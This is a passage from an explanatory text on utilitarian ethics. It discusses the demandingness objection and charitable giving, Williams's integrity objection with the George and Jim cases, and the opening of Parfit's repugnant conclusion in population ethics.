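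Neither principle assumes utilitarianism. Both concern preventing harm rather than promoting happiness, and Singer counted doing something "wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice, so someone who believes in moral constraints could accept either principle. A critic who rejects utilitarianism as too demanding therefore still has to explain what is wrong with Singer's argument.

One answer is that a single rescue is a poor model for a problem that never ends. Tanyi describes someone deciding whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that could use it to help save a child from a crippling illness. Giving one pound is easy, but the same reasoning applies to the next pound, and if he keeps giving he will eventually be very poor. Nearly everyone would ruin a suit to save one child, but if a different child fell into the pond every hour, many people would think that at some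 point they could go home. Singer's principle applies to each rescue separately. He and critics who accept his verdict about the pond probably disagree mainly about whether earlier sacrifices reduce what a person owes now.

### How much to give

Saving a life through charity costs much more than muddy clothes. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that the average cost per life saved ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets, based on funding from 2022 to 2024. A net costs only about $6, but most of the children who sleep under one would have survived anyway. GiveWell estimated that a 2020 grant would pay for 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for every 940 nets.

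Many people also still need help. According to GiveWell (2026), more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes.

A simple model shows where the utilitarian demand would stop. Suppose that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of her income, so that doubling her income adds the same amount of welfare whether she starts out rich or poor. An extra dollar is then worth 1/y to someone living on y dollars a year. If a fraction k of each dollar she gives reaches somebody living on c dollars a year, her gift is worth k/c to the recipient. She should keep giving as long as

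k/c > 1/y, which means as long as y > c/k.

If c is $600 and k is 0.5, she should give until she has $1,200 a year left. If no money were lost on the way, she would have to give until she had $600, the same as the recipient. The $600 figure is realistic for some places. Yglesias (2026) writes in *How to be a good person while crushing our Substack enemies* that in rural Rwanda a month's rent might be $7 and a typical person's food $35, which comes to $504 a year.

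Nobody could live on $1,200 a year in a rich country without help. If the donor needs $15,000 to get by, and her welfare depends on the logarithm of what she has above that, then by the same calculation she may keep $16,200. But the model only covers gifts of money. If half the money is lost on the way, giving $4,500 would double the incomes of about four people for a year. Spending it on preventing malaria could save a child who goes on to live for decades. Each dollar then does more good for others, so the amount she may keep falls again.

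### Burnout and influence on others

The calculation treats each year's giving separately, but what a person gives this year can affect how much she earns and gives later. Suppose a lawyer takes home $100,000 a year. If she lives on $30,000 and gives the rest for 30 years, she gives $2.1 million, enough to save about 467 lives at $4,500 each. If she instead tries to live on $1,200 and gives $98,800 a year, but breaks down after three years and never works again, she gives $296,400, enough to save about 66 lives.

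So the lawyer should keep what she needs to stay healthy and good at her job. She should also consider how her life looks to others. If people associate utilitarianism with misery, fewer of them will want to give. Living on $40,000 instead of $30,000 would reduce her donations by $10,000 a year, but she would make up the difference if her more attractive example persuaded a colleague to start giving that much.

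These considerations lower the demand a great deal, from destitution to something like a modest middle-class life. But each extra dollar she keeps adds only a little to her own welfare directly, so keeping it is justified only if it also leads to more good elsewhere. If she could manage just as well on $25,000, she should, because the extra $5,000 would save about one more life every year. She may also have to take a better-paid job that she likes less. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook that Chappell co-wrote, discusses burnout and other people's expectations but concedes that most of us could still be doing more.

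### Giving one's own interests extra weight

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed a more direct way to limit the demand. He gives each person a prerogative to count her own welfare M times as much as anyone else's and then do whatever has the best outcome under that weighting. She may also choose to make the larger sacrifice, so generosity beyond duty becomes possible again.

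In the simple model, this raises what she may keep from c/k to M × c/k. With M at 10, she may keep $12,000 a year, and to keep $60,000 she needs an M of 50. A prerogative that protects an ordinary affluent life must therefore be very large.

Kagan saw a serious problem with letting people give their own interests extra weight in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). If I may do this when deciding whether to help someone, it seems I may also do it when deciding whether to harm someone. If I may count my interests 50 times as much as other people's (M = 50), I could kill a stranger for his money as long as the money was worth more to me than a fiftieth of what he would lose. Most people who want a prerogative to favor their own interests don't want it to permit this kind of harm.

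Scheffler replied that consequentialists have indirect reasons to treat causing harm as more serious than allowing it. David Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), thinks this doesn't answer Kagan's general criticism. The obvious solution is to add a constraint against harming people, but that makes the limit on sacrifice depend on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Someone who has given up constraints then can't simply keep a prerogative as a compromise.

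### Doing only one's fair share

Liam Murphy thinks the trouble with utilitarian demands is their unfairness rather than their size. When most affluent people give little, a utilitarian has to make up for what they fail to do. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argued that each of us need only sacrifice as much as we would have to if everyone did their part.

If the world's rich shared the cost of fighting global poverty, each might have to give very little. If preventing each of four million child deaths cost $4,500, the total would be $18 billion a year, or $18 from each of the world's richest billion people. The real total would be much higher, because the cost per life would rise once the cheapest lives had been saved. But even if the average cost per life were fifty times as high, each person's share would be only $900 a year.

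Singer had already considered a version of this argument. On this version, if everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so I need to give only £5. He pointed out that this conclusion would follow if everyone else were actually giving £5, but they aren't, so I can prevent more suffering by giving more. Similarly, if two children are drowning in the pond and another bystander walks away, Murphy's principle seems to let me save one child and leave the other, since I have done my share.

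A defender could say that emergencies in front of us fall under a separate duty of rescue. That would explain why we must save the second child, but the defender would then need to explain why a distant child's death isn't an emergency too. Murphy is right that it is unfair to leave the work to a few people. But this unfairness gives them a complaint against everyone who does nothing, and it isn't obvious why it should count against the child.

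Other people's giving does matter to a utilitarian in a different way, because it changes how much good the next dollar does. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would commit $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. He acknowledged that more funding makes each further grant less cost-effective. If it halved the good done by each donated dollar, the limit in the simple model would rise from $1,200 to $2,400. But Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund, so individual donors can't yet conclude that others have done enough.

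### Good enough, better and worse, and blame

Other utilitarians keep the equal weights but drop the requirement to choose the best act. A satisficing utilitarian might require people to produce, say, 70% of the good they could. This may not help the lawyer much. Ignoring burnout, 70% of $98,800 is $69,160, which leaves her with about $31,000. A lower percentage would leave her with more. But suppose she can save ten children by pressing one button or seven by pressing another, without sacrificing anything either way. Even the 70% rule lets her save only seven, which seems plainly wrong. Satisficers can avoid this by limiting how much people must sacrifice instead of how much good they must do, but then they are defending a kind of prerogative.

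Scalar utilitarians, such as Norcross, say only that giving 10% of one's income is better than giving 1%, that giving 50% is better still, and so on. They don't claim that anyone is required to give, so their view can't be too demanding. But it still implies that the lawyer has most moral reason to give away nearly everything beyond what she needs to keep going, which is what the critic found hard to believe. Scalar utilitarians also can't say that a murderer has crossed a line that someone who gives too little has not, only that his act was much worse than the alternatives.

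A third option keeps the usual account of wrongness but separates it from blame. For a utilitarian, blaming someone is an act like any other, justified only if it does good. Blaming people who give 10% for not giving 50% would probably discourage them, so it is better to praise them.

Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* tests this reply with the case of Harriet Tubman. After escaping from slavery, she made between 13 and 19 journeys back to Maryland and rescued between 70 and 300 people, despite rewards posted for her capture and a head injury that caused seizures. She could probably have managed one more trip, or rescued people who were easier to reach instead of going to areas where she had family. Maximizing consequentialism seems to imply that she acted wrongly, which is absurd if it means that she was selfish.

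A utilitarian can say that Tubman deserves enormous praise and that criticizing her would do only harm. This removes most of the absurdity of calling her conduct wrong, since "wrong" now means only that something better was possible. But this isn't quite the praise most people think she earned, because it depends on its effects. They think she did far more than morality required, and would think so even if praising her had no effect on anybody.

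### Joe's kidney

Sobel's 2007 article attacks the objection itself. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialists say that Joe must give her a kidney, and many people think this asks too much of him. Sobel replies by looking at the case from Sally's side:

1. Joe would lose something important by giving up a kidney, but Sally will lose much more if he doesn't.
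2. Consequentialism requires Joe to bear his loss. The rival view permits him to let Sally bear hers.
3. If a theory were too demanding simply because of how much it costs someone, Sally would have a stronger complaint against the rival view than Joe has against consequentialism.
4. People who make the demandingness objection think that only Joe has a complaint.
5. So they must already believe that costs a theory requires people to bear matter more than equal or larger costs that it permits to befall them.
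6. Consequentialists reject that belief, so the objection assumes that consequentialism is false instead of showing it.

Sobel concludes that we should reject consequentialism "independently of the Objection or not at all", where the Objection is that consequentialism demands too much. He thinks prerogatives and satisficing seem less demanding only because we count the sacrifices they spare the helper and overlook what the person who goes without help loses.

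Ordinary judgments about promises support him. A man who freely promises to help twenty people can't complain that morality demands too much by requiring him to keep his word, however great the sacrifice. Ordinary morality also forbids Sally to steal Joe's kidney, even though she will die without it, and people seldom call that too demanding. In both cases, our sense of whether a demand is excessive seems to follow from what we think the person owes.

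One might answer that "demand" just means what a theory requires. Sobel accepts that we can use the word that way, but we would then need a reason to care more about demands than about other burdens. Murphy offers a possible reason, arguing that if others are merely permitted to help me and do so, we don't credit the moral theory with the benefit, so we shouldn't blame it for harms it merely permits either. Sobel asks us to imagine ordinary morality with one change: anybody may do anything to Joe. That morality requires nothing new of anyone, yet Joe could reasonably say it was terribly demanding on him.

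Fiona Woollard's better answer is that morality should generally be something we can reasonably expect people to choose to follow. Joe has to decide whether to help Sally, so what he would sacrifice affects whether we can reasonably expect him to help in a way that her loss doesn't. This explains why we focus on the helper's sacrifice without simply assuming that the sacrifices morality requires matter more than other losses.

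Sobel makes two objections to Woollard's answer. First, it works only if people have strong reasons to favor themselves and morality must adjust to those reasons. One could instead think that Joe has a very strong reason to save Sally's life, or that morality sometimes requires more than he has most reason to do. Second, the answer doesn't explain why Sally must not steal the kidney, since she loses more by obeying that rule than Joe would lose by donating. Explaining this requires the claim that taking a kidney is worse than refusing to give one, which again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing.

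Sobel seems right that the size of a sacrifice can't by itself refute utilitarianism. But as he acknowledges, his argument doesn't answer a more modest objection. Someone can be confident that Joe may keep his kidney without having a theory of why, and can treat this judgment as evidence against any theory that implies otherwise. The explanation might be Joe's right to his own body or the difference between harming and not helping. To answer this objection, a utilitarian has to argue that the judgment is unreliable. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* does this, using neuroscience to argue that intuitions should have only a modest role in moral reasoning.

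### Saints and soldiers

Susan Wolf argued in *Moral Saints* (1982) that we wouldn't want to be people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry has none left for playing the oboe or reading novels, and without such interests he seems to be missing much of what makes a life good. Bernard Williams had objected in 1973 that utilitarians leave no proper place for a person's deepest commitments, but Wolf's objection applies even to someone deeply committed to helping others.

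A utilitarian can agree that a world of saints would be dull and still think that many people should spend less on oboes while children are dying of malaria. Wolf thought that moral goodness was only one of the standards by which we can reasonably judge a life, and she didn't conclude that we should make morality easier until it fits an attractive one. If she is right, utilitarianism might be correct about what is morally best without settling what a person should do all things considered. That would protect it as a theory of morality but take away some of its authority as a guide to action.

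A comparison with war suggests there is no fixed limit on how much people can be morally required to sacrifice. Many people think citizens may have to give up their property or even their lives to defeat a cruel regime. *The Demandingness Objection* points out that the stakes today are just as high, because hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and that donating money is a much smaller sacrifice than dying in battle.

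But wars usually end, governments try to spread the burden through conscription and taxes, and soldiers defend a community that has also protected them. Someone who gives to distant strangers may have to do so for her whole life while her neighbors do nothing. So a critic can accept heavy wartime duties without accepting equally heavy duties to the poor, but it is then harder for her to claim that *no* moral duty could take over a person's life.

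### If everyone gave

Many defenders of utilitarianism say that it demands so much only because so few affluent people help. If everyone did their part, poverty would shrink and so would the demands. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020) that this overlooks people not yet born. If their welfare counts as much as ours and there could be vastly more of them, improving the long-term future may do more good than helping people who are poor today. In that case, there would still be valuable work to do after everyone had enough to eat.

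This also affects Murphy's proposal. Suppose each affluent person's fair share of ending poverty is $900 a year, but reducing the risk of human extinction could usefully absorb a quarter of the world's income. Each person's fair share would then be very large even if everybody cooperated. Mogensen's conclusion depends on how much we can do for the distant future and on whether it is good to make sure more people exist, both of which are disputed. If he is right, utilitarianism would remain demanding even in a much fairer world.

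### Whether people will comply

People who say that utilitarianism is too demanding sometimes mean that it is false, because it is morally permissible to keep a kidney that someone else needs. At other times they mean that preaching it would be useless or harmful, because hardly anyone would obey it. The second complaint could be true even if utilitarianism is correct about which acts are right.

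Suppose 1,000 people each earn $60,000, and half of them would give 10% of their income if asked, but only one in twenty would give 50%. Asking for 10% would raise $3 million and asking for 50% would raise $1.5 million, so a utilitarian should ask for 10%. Sidgwick and the philosopher J. O. Urmson both argued that a basic moral code shouldn't demand much more than ordinary people can manage, because they may otherwise stop following it altogether.

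Singer thought this underestimated how much people's behavior depends on what others expect of them. A request to give half will sound absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous, but it might not in a society used to higher standards. How much to ask for is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could change over time.

He added that these arguments concern only what we should require of other people. The lawyer can't excuse herself from giving $70,000 by pointing out that most of her colleagues would refuse. She might predict that she would give up after a year if she aimed for half her income, whereas she could keep giving 10% for 30 years and end up giving six times as much. If she is right, she should plan on 10%. But she is predicting her own choices, and if she is able to keep giving half, the utilitarian will say that she ought to.

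## Integrity, personal commitments and responsibility for what others do

According to utilitarianism, a person ought to give up a cause, a career or a moral conviction if doing so would do the most good. Bernard Williams thought the size of such sacrifices was a real problem, but he made a different objection in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973). He argued that utilitarians can't coherently describe how a person's actions are related to what that person cares about most. He called what they leave out "integrity", meaning something closer to wholeness than to honesty.

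### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the post will then go to someone without these scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

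Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town and finds twenty inhabitants tied up against a wall. Soldiers picked them at random and are about to shoot them to discourage protests against the government. Since Jim is an honored guest, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one of the prisoners himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners and villagers are begging him to accept.

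A utilitarian would say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. Even so, it bothered him that a utilitarian finds the answer in Jim's case obvious. To the utilitarian, one death is better than twenty, and once we have checked the facts, there is nothing more to think about. Williams thought this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for his own actions.

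Killing is easier to accept in Jim's case than in the surgeon's. The surgeon's healthy patient would have lived, whereas whoever Jim shoots would have died anyway, so accepting the offer leaves none of the prisoners worse off. Many people who believe in moral constraints would therefore let Jim shoot, though they would still expect him to find it terrible.

### Responsibility for what others do

Consequentialists accept what Williams called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent, including harm that results from other people's choices, as for what I bring about myself. Williams saw this as an extension of impartiality. Many moral theories imply that it doesn't matter in itself whether a harm falls on me or on you, and consequentialists add that it doesn't matter in itself which of us produces it.

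If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the massacre. But Williams denied that Jim would have *made* it happen. The captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. He and Pedro have their own plans, and Jim's refusal only leaves them free to carry those plans out.

Williams based his objection on the difference between my projects and someone else's, because he thought the distinction between acting and failing to act was too unclear to settle hard cases. On the utilitarian view, other people's bad projects can determine what I ought to do as much as their good ones can. In Williams's example, George has to help develop weapons he hates because someone else is keen to develop them faster.

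A utilitarian can reply that what we ought to do always depends on circumstances we didn't choose. Suppose a rockfall has trapped the twenty people, and Jim can free nineteen of them only by shifting a boulder that will crush the last. It would be strange if he had less reason to save the nineteen when a murderer threatens them than when a rockfall does. If Jim refuses, Pedro is the murderer, not Jim, and that clearly matters when we decide whom to blame. It is less clear that it should affect what Jim does while he can still save people.

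This reply fits George's case less well, because he would be spending years on work he thinks nobody should do, rather than committing one terrible act in an emergency. During those years, the work would be his project too.

### Feelings as evidence and feelings as costs

Some utilitarians would try to soften these answers by counting the effects on George and Jim. George might be miserable in the laboratory, and Jim might have nightmares for life. Williams thought this reply failed by utilitarian standards. Even if shooting a man ruined Jim's life, that would be one ruined life against nineteen saved. And if shooting was right, Jim's guilt is a mistake from a utilitarian point of view, so utilitarians shouldn't encourage it by giving it much weight.

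Utilitarians can use the same reasoning to accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness. If he refuses to shoot because he couldn't bear it, nineteen people die to spare his feelings. Williams admitted that the accusation is unsettling, but he thought utilitarians who make it assume what they need to prove, because they treat Jim's horror as an unpleasant experience, like nausea. To Jim, the horror expresses the thought that it would be wrong to kill this man. We can't determine whether that thought is correct by measuring how unpleasant it is.

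Williams thought that our moral relation to the world consists partly of our moral feelings and our sense of what we could live with. Someone who came to regard his own moral feelings as mere discomforts would be treating them as events outside his moral self, and so would lose his integrity.

A utilitarian has a better response than calling Jim squeamish. She can agree that his horror is evidence about what is right, and then ask how good that evidence is. A strong aversion to killing is usually reliable because refusing to kill people usually means that they live. Here it doesn't, so the feeling may be a poor guide. But arguing this way means trying to understand the feeling, as Williams thought one should, instead of discounting it or adding it to the bad consequences. He suggested asking how far Jim's objection to killing people is an objection to their *being killed*. If it is mostly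 that, Jim has good reason to shoot.

### Projects and commitments

Williams used the word "project" broadly, to cover wanting food for one's family, pursuing an interest in music, and supporting the abolition of chemical weapons. A utilitarian has such projects too, along with the general project of bringing about the best outcomes. Williams argued that this general project would be empty unless people had other projects, because it would have almost nothing to promote.

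He called a project a "commitment" when a person is deeply identified with it. People can be committed to a person, a cause, a career or even the pursuit of danger. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, illustrates this with opera. Someone who likes the tune of an aria may buy a ticket, but an opera-lover studies the form, follows new productions and defends its value in arguments. Her love of opera is part of who she is. Hunger, by contrast, can be overwhelming without defining anyone's character.

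Williams thought that people with commitments might well be happier than people without them, so utilitarians have a reason to want them to exist. But a committed person who is himself a utilitarian must treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among all those he can affect. George's opposition to the weapons goes into the calculation along with his rival's enthusiasm for them. Williams asked how a man can regard a project around which he has built his life as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one", just because other people's plans have made giving it up the way to get the best outcome. To expect this is to turn him into a channel between everyone's projects and the best outcome. It alienates him from his actions, since they no longer come from his own convictions.

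### What kind of objection this is

Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, so Richard Hare was wrong to take both George and Jim as counterexamples, cases in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. Williams did say plainly that the utilitarian solution would be wrong in George's case, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) suggests he didn't think so. But he didn't rest his case against utilitarianism on that judgment. He later wrote that any resonance the two stories have "is not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition".

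A utilitarian can answer these cases fairly easily if they are meant as counterexamples. If George could delay a weapon that would otherwise kill thousands of people, many of us would think he should take the job, and his refusal would start to look like a concern for his own moral purity. If his presence would make little difference, the only benefit to weigh against his misery is the salary.

In 2000, Elizabeth Ashford read Williams's integrity objection as a complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding because it requires people to give up commitments central to who they are. She replied that any plausible morality requires this in an emergency, and that the present state of the world is "a constant emergency situation", because affluent people can always help someone whose vital interests are under threat. Williams himself wrote in 1985 that we should be more concerned about the suffering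 of people elsewhere.

Ashford replies strongly to the complaint she describes, but that complaint doesn't match Williams's text very well. Williams separated the question of how much we must do to improve the world from the problem that George and Jim illustrate. He also thought it perfectly reasonable to expect people to give up many of their projects when others stand to gain more. In material terms, the utilitarian answer makes George better off, because he gets a salary and his children's mother is less exhausted.

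Venkatesh interprets Williams as making a claim about psychology:

1. Someone who is committed to a project doesn't treat giving it up as one of his options.
2. Someone who accepts utilitarianism must be prepared to treat giving up any project as an option, because circumstances could always arise in which giving it up would do the most good.
3. So nobody can both accept utilitarianism and have commitments.
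4. An adequate moral theory should allow people to have commitments.
5. So utilitarianism is not an adequate moral theory.

The first step allows that a committed person may sometimes give way. If someone held a gun to his wife's head, George could sign the contract and still be a committed opponent of chemical weapons. As Venkatesh says, a person who wouldn't drop a project even to stop Satan from inflicting untold suffering on humanity would be a fanatic. But George doesn't normally consider working on weapons an option. If events force him to consider it, he has to think in a new and disturbing way, whereas a utilitarian would weigh the costs and benefits as with any other choice.

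This interpretation fits Williams's words best. He asks how a man could *regard* his deepest project as dispensable, and elsewhere in the essay he describes people for whom certain acts are unthinkable, meaning they would find it dishonorable even to consider them. The interpretation also explains how he could think both that Jim should probably shoot and that something has gone wrong if Jim finds the decision easy.

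The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more sweeping claim to Williams, that a person who decides everything from an impartial point of view isn't really an agent at all. That is hard to believe, because a doctor who decides which casualties to treat first so as to save the most lives is acting on her own convictions, and she may have built her life around them. Helping others can itself be a commitment, and Williams allowed that maximizing good outcomes could be someone's project.

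But this answer helps only people whose deepest commitment is to the general good. Suppose a nurse has devoted her life to fighting malaria. If she learns that she could do slightly more good by working on tuberculosis, a utilitarian will say she ought to switch. If she is willing to, she was never committed to fighting malaria in particular. Most people are attached to particular causes, and even more to particular people, so the psychological objection still applies to them.

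### One thought too many

Friendship and love make this problem easier to see. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagined that you are recovering in a hospital, bored and lonely, when Smith visits. You tell him what a good friend he is. He answers that he was only doing his duty, and you gradually realize that he means it. It would be no better if he had come because he thought no other visit would produce more happiness.

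Stocker concluded that modern moral theories separate our reasons from our motives. A utilitarian justifies Smith's hospital visit by the good it does, but a friend comes because he wants to see you. If Smith lets the justification become his motive, he stops being much of a friend. If he doesn't, his motive differs from what he believes makes the visit worth making. Stocker thought a person divided this way was missing something important in life.

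Williams made a similar point in 1976 with the case of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would look for a principle that permits him to save her. Williams said that the man's wife might hope he would be moved simply by the thought that she was his wife. He would have "one thought too many" if he was also moved by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

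Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, adds the case of John, who seems to be a model husband. When a friend praises how well he looks after his wife, Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He also feels great affection for her. Anne could still be hurt by this answer, because she and their marriage hardly figure in it. Another character, Helen, has the same fault in a non-utilitarian form. After nursing a friend through depression, she tells her that she deserved the help because of all she had done for Helen. So the problem isn't unique to utilitarians, though it may be worse for them because they are supposed to care about everyone equally.

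### Railton's reply

Railton approaches the problem through a puzzle about selfishness. Someone who does everything for his own happiness will probably miss out on friendship, and so will be less happy than people who care about their friends for the friends' sake. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. On a coach's advice, the player concentrates on the game itself, learns to love playing and wins more often. He doesn't have to hide from himself that he still wants to win, and he would have gone back to his old approach if he had started to lose more.

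In the same way, a "sophisticated consequentialist" tries to lead the life that does the most good without always thinking about the general good. Railton's example is Juan, who says he is so attentive to his wife, Linda, because he loves her and even likes her, and because doing things for her means a lot to him. But he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. If Linda were drowning, Juan would dive in because it was Linda, without thinking about what morality permits. Norcross (1997), in *Consequentialism and commitment*, also argues that consequentialists can act directly from natural affection and have genuine commitments to people without deceiving themselves.

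This challenges the first step of Venkatesh's reconstruction. Railton says "contingency is not expendability". A woman who would leave her husband if the marriage made them both wretched can still love him for his own sake. A father who is devoted to his wife and to his child can't put each of them above everything else, because he might have to choose between them. So a commitment can be real even if the person can imagine giving it up.

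Railton also thinks it can be good to stand back from one's commitments. People often form them when young, under the influence of their family, class or culture, and someone who never examines them loses some of his autonomy. A loving parent may favor one child too much, and needs enough distance to notice it. A person can ask whether one of his commitments is worth keeping without stepping completely outside his own life and putting a value on everything in it, which Williams doubted anyone could do.

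This reply has limits. Later in the article, Juan and Linda live in different cities. She seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by consequentialist standards, even if Juan is right to be the sort of man who would make it. Juan no longer has one thought too many, but he may have to believe that he acts wrongly when he acts from love, which is close to the split that worried Stocker.

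*An Individual Reality, Separate from Oneself* suggests why Railton and Williams may partly be addressing different problems. In its account, Railton treats alienation as a split between the rational and emotional parts of the self, while Williams stresses that an agent's commitments belong to *her* and are part of what it is to be an agent. Railton's remedy lets Juan's affection guide him directly, but his marriage still has to be justified by its contribution to the general good.

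Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, locate the problem both in the indirect consequentialist's motives and in the conditions under which he would continue a friendship. The obvious reply is that every friendship has conditions. Most of us would drop a friend who turned out to be a murderer. *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* describes friendship as an ideal that covers our actions, motives and emotions, but even this ideal permits abandoning a friend for serious moral reasons.

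The utilitarian's condition is different because it doesn't require the reasons to be serious. Suppose that, counting all effects, keeping up a friendship would produce 100 units of welfare and spending the time on a lonelier stranger would produce 101. A utilitarian ought to choose the stranger. In practice he will rarely know this, and if he keeps reviewing his friendships they will be worse, so he may never act on the condition. His friend could still reasonably mind that he thinks so small a gain would justify leaving her.

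Another utilitarian reply doesn't separate motives from justification. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook that Chappell co-wrote, calls it the "subsumption strategy". On this view, caring about the general good just means caring about particular people, including Linda, so the general good doesn't compete with her for Juan's concern. When he helps her for her own sake, his motive is already utilitarian. This deals with the coldness of John's answer, but it doesn't give Linda what she probably wants most, which is for Juan to care about her *more* than he cares about a stranger.

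### Doing without commitment

Venkatesh defends utilitarianism more boldly. He agrees with Williams that a utilitarian cannot have commitments in Williams's sense, but he denies that a moral theory has to leave room for them. He argues that several principles with much wider appeal than utilitarianism also leave no room for them.

One principle is that we ought at least to consider saving people near us from serious and urgent danger. Someone on her way to an interview for her dream job should consider missing it to save a drowning child. If Ashford is right about the state of the world, and if global trade makes distant people near to us in the morally important sense, this principle applies to us almost all the time.

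Another principle comes from the Kantian idea that we shouldn't regard other people as mere tools. Venkatesh takes this to mean that if I use other people's work to pursue a project, I should sometimes be prepared to give up the project for their sake. This applies to almost every project. A birdwatcher, for example, depends on the people who made her binoculars and coat. She also depends on living in a society that recognizes birdwatching as a way to spend one's time, as the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out.

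Venkatesh's third principle, taken from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, is that people who contribute to unjust social structures share a responsibility to change them. Someone who loves affordable fashion and is serious about campaigning against sweatshops has to be willing to lose her hobby, since it might no longer be possible if the campaign succeeds.

Venkatesh also argues that the charge of alienation applies to the critics' own position. Regarding our projects as dispensable may distance us from them somewhat, but refusing to do so cuts us off from other people, since we then won't let their needs count when our commitments are at stake. He adds that this refusal makes us misunderstand the projects themselves, because other people provide the materials and ideas for them and are much of the reason they matter. An artist or scientist would find her work much less meaningful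 if nobody were ever going to use or enjoy it.

In rejecting commitment, Venkatesh objects only to ruling out in advance that one might have to give something up, and people can be devoted to each other without doing that. One chapter of his doctoral thesis also argues against commitment, and he does not contradict it when he thanks his partner in the acknowledgments for showing him the joys of a kind of commitment that he endorses wholeheartedly.

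His argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that a decent person's deepest projects must never be open to question, but it gives less support to utilitarianism itself. Under the principles about rescue and about using others, we should reconsider our projects when someone is in grave danger or has a strong claim on us. These principles don't imply that the nurse should leave malaria work to produce slightly more total good. Venkatesh considers the narrower objection that commitments may be given up, but not for utilitarian reasons. He correctly replies that this amounts to the more general complaint that utilitarians cite the wrong moral reasons, but that complaint still needs an answer.

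A prerogative to give one's own projects extra weight would let the nurse keep working on malaria and let Juan visit Linda. It would do less for George, who thinks that developing these weapons is wrong. The job would serve his own interests quite well, so he isn't asking for permission to favor them. A prerogative would at most allow him to refuse the job, while leaving him just as free to accept it.

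## Population size and the repugnant conclusion

Many choices affect how many people will ever live, so utilitarians have to decide what an extra life is worth. On the total view, adding a happy person makes the world better by as much welfare as that person's life contains. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that this view makes any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life worse than some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

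Suppose that population A contains 10 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each, and population Z contains 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 3 each. As before, a life at zero is neither good nor bad. Total welfare is 1,000 billion in A and 3,000 billion in Z, so Z is better on the total view. The people in Z might have nothing bad in their lives, but little that is good except muzak and potatoes. Gustaf Arrhenius (2022) notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Sidgwick had seen this implication in 1874.

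In 2003 Arrhenius described an even harder case to accept, the "very repugnant conclusion". If we add 10 billion people in agony, each at −100, to population Z, the total falls to 2,000 billion, which is still higher than A's. On the total view, this combined population is therefore better than A, where everyone flourishes.

### Reaching Z without utilitarianism

We can reach the same conclusion from premises that many non-utilitarians accept, using a third population, A+. This makes it harder to treat the conclusion as a simple refutation of the total view.

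| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the added people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality.
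3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. So Z is better than A.

Arrhenius calls the principle behind step 1 "Dominance Addition". It is weaker than Parfit's mere addition principle, according to which adding people with lives worth living never makes a population worse if nobody else is affected. Dominance Addition applies only when the original people gain too, as they do in A+. Some egalitarians still reject the step, since A is perfectly equal and A+ is extremely unequal. They then have to say that it would be better if 990 billion people with worthwhile lives had never existed, even though the other ten billion would be worse off.

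The economist Yew-Kwang Ng called the principle behind step 2 "non-antiegalitarianism". Utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians can all accept it. Someone who believes in limited aggregation might not, because moving from A+ to Z takes 98 units from each of ten billion people to give 2 units to each of the others. Arrhenius avoids this objection by using smaller steps, in which the best-off people fall only from 101 to 99 while the rest rise from 95 to 99. We then add more people, improve the lives of everyone already there, and equalize welfare again. After enough rounds, everybody's life is barely worth living. Like the spectrum argument about headaches, this argument relies on many small trades and on transitivity, the assumption in step 3. Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity in both arguments.

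### Views on which A is better

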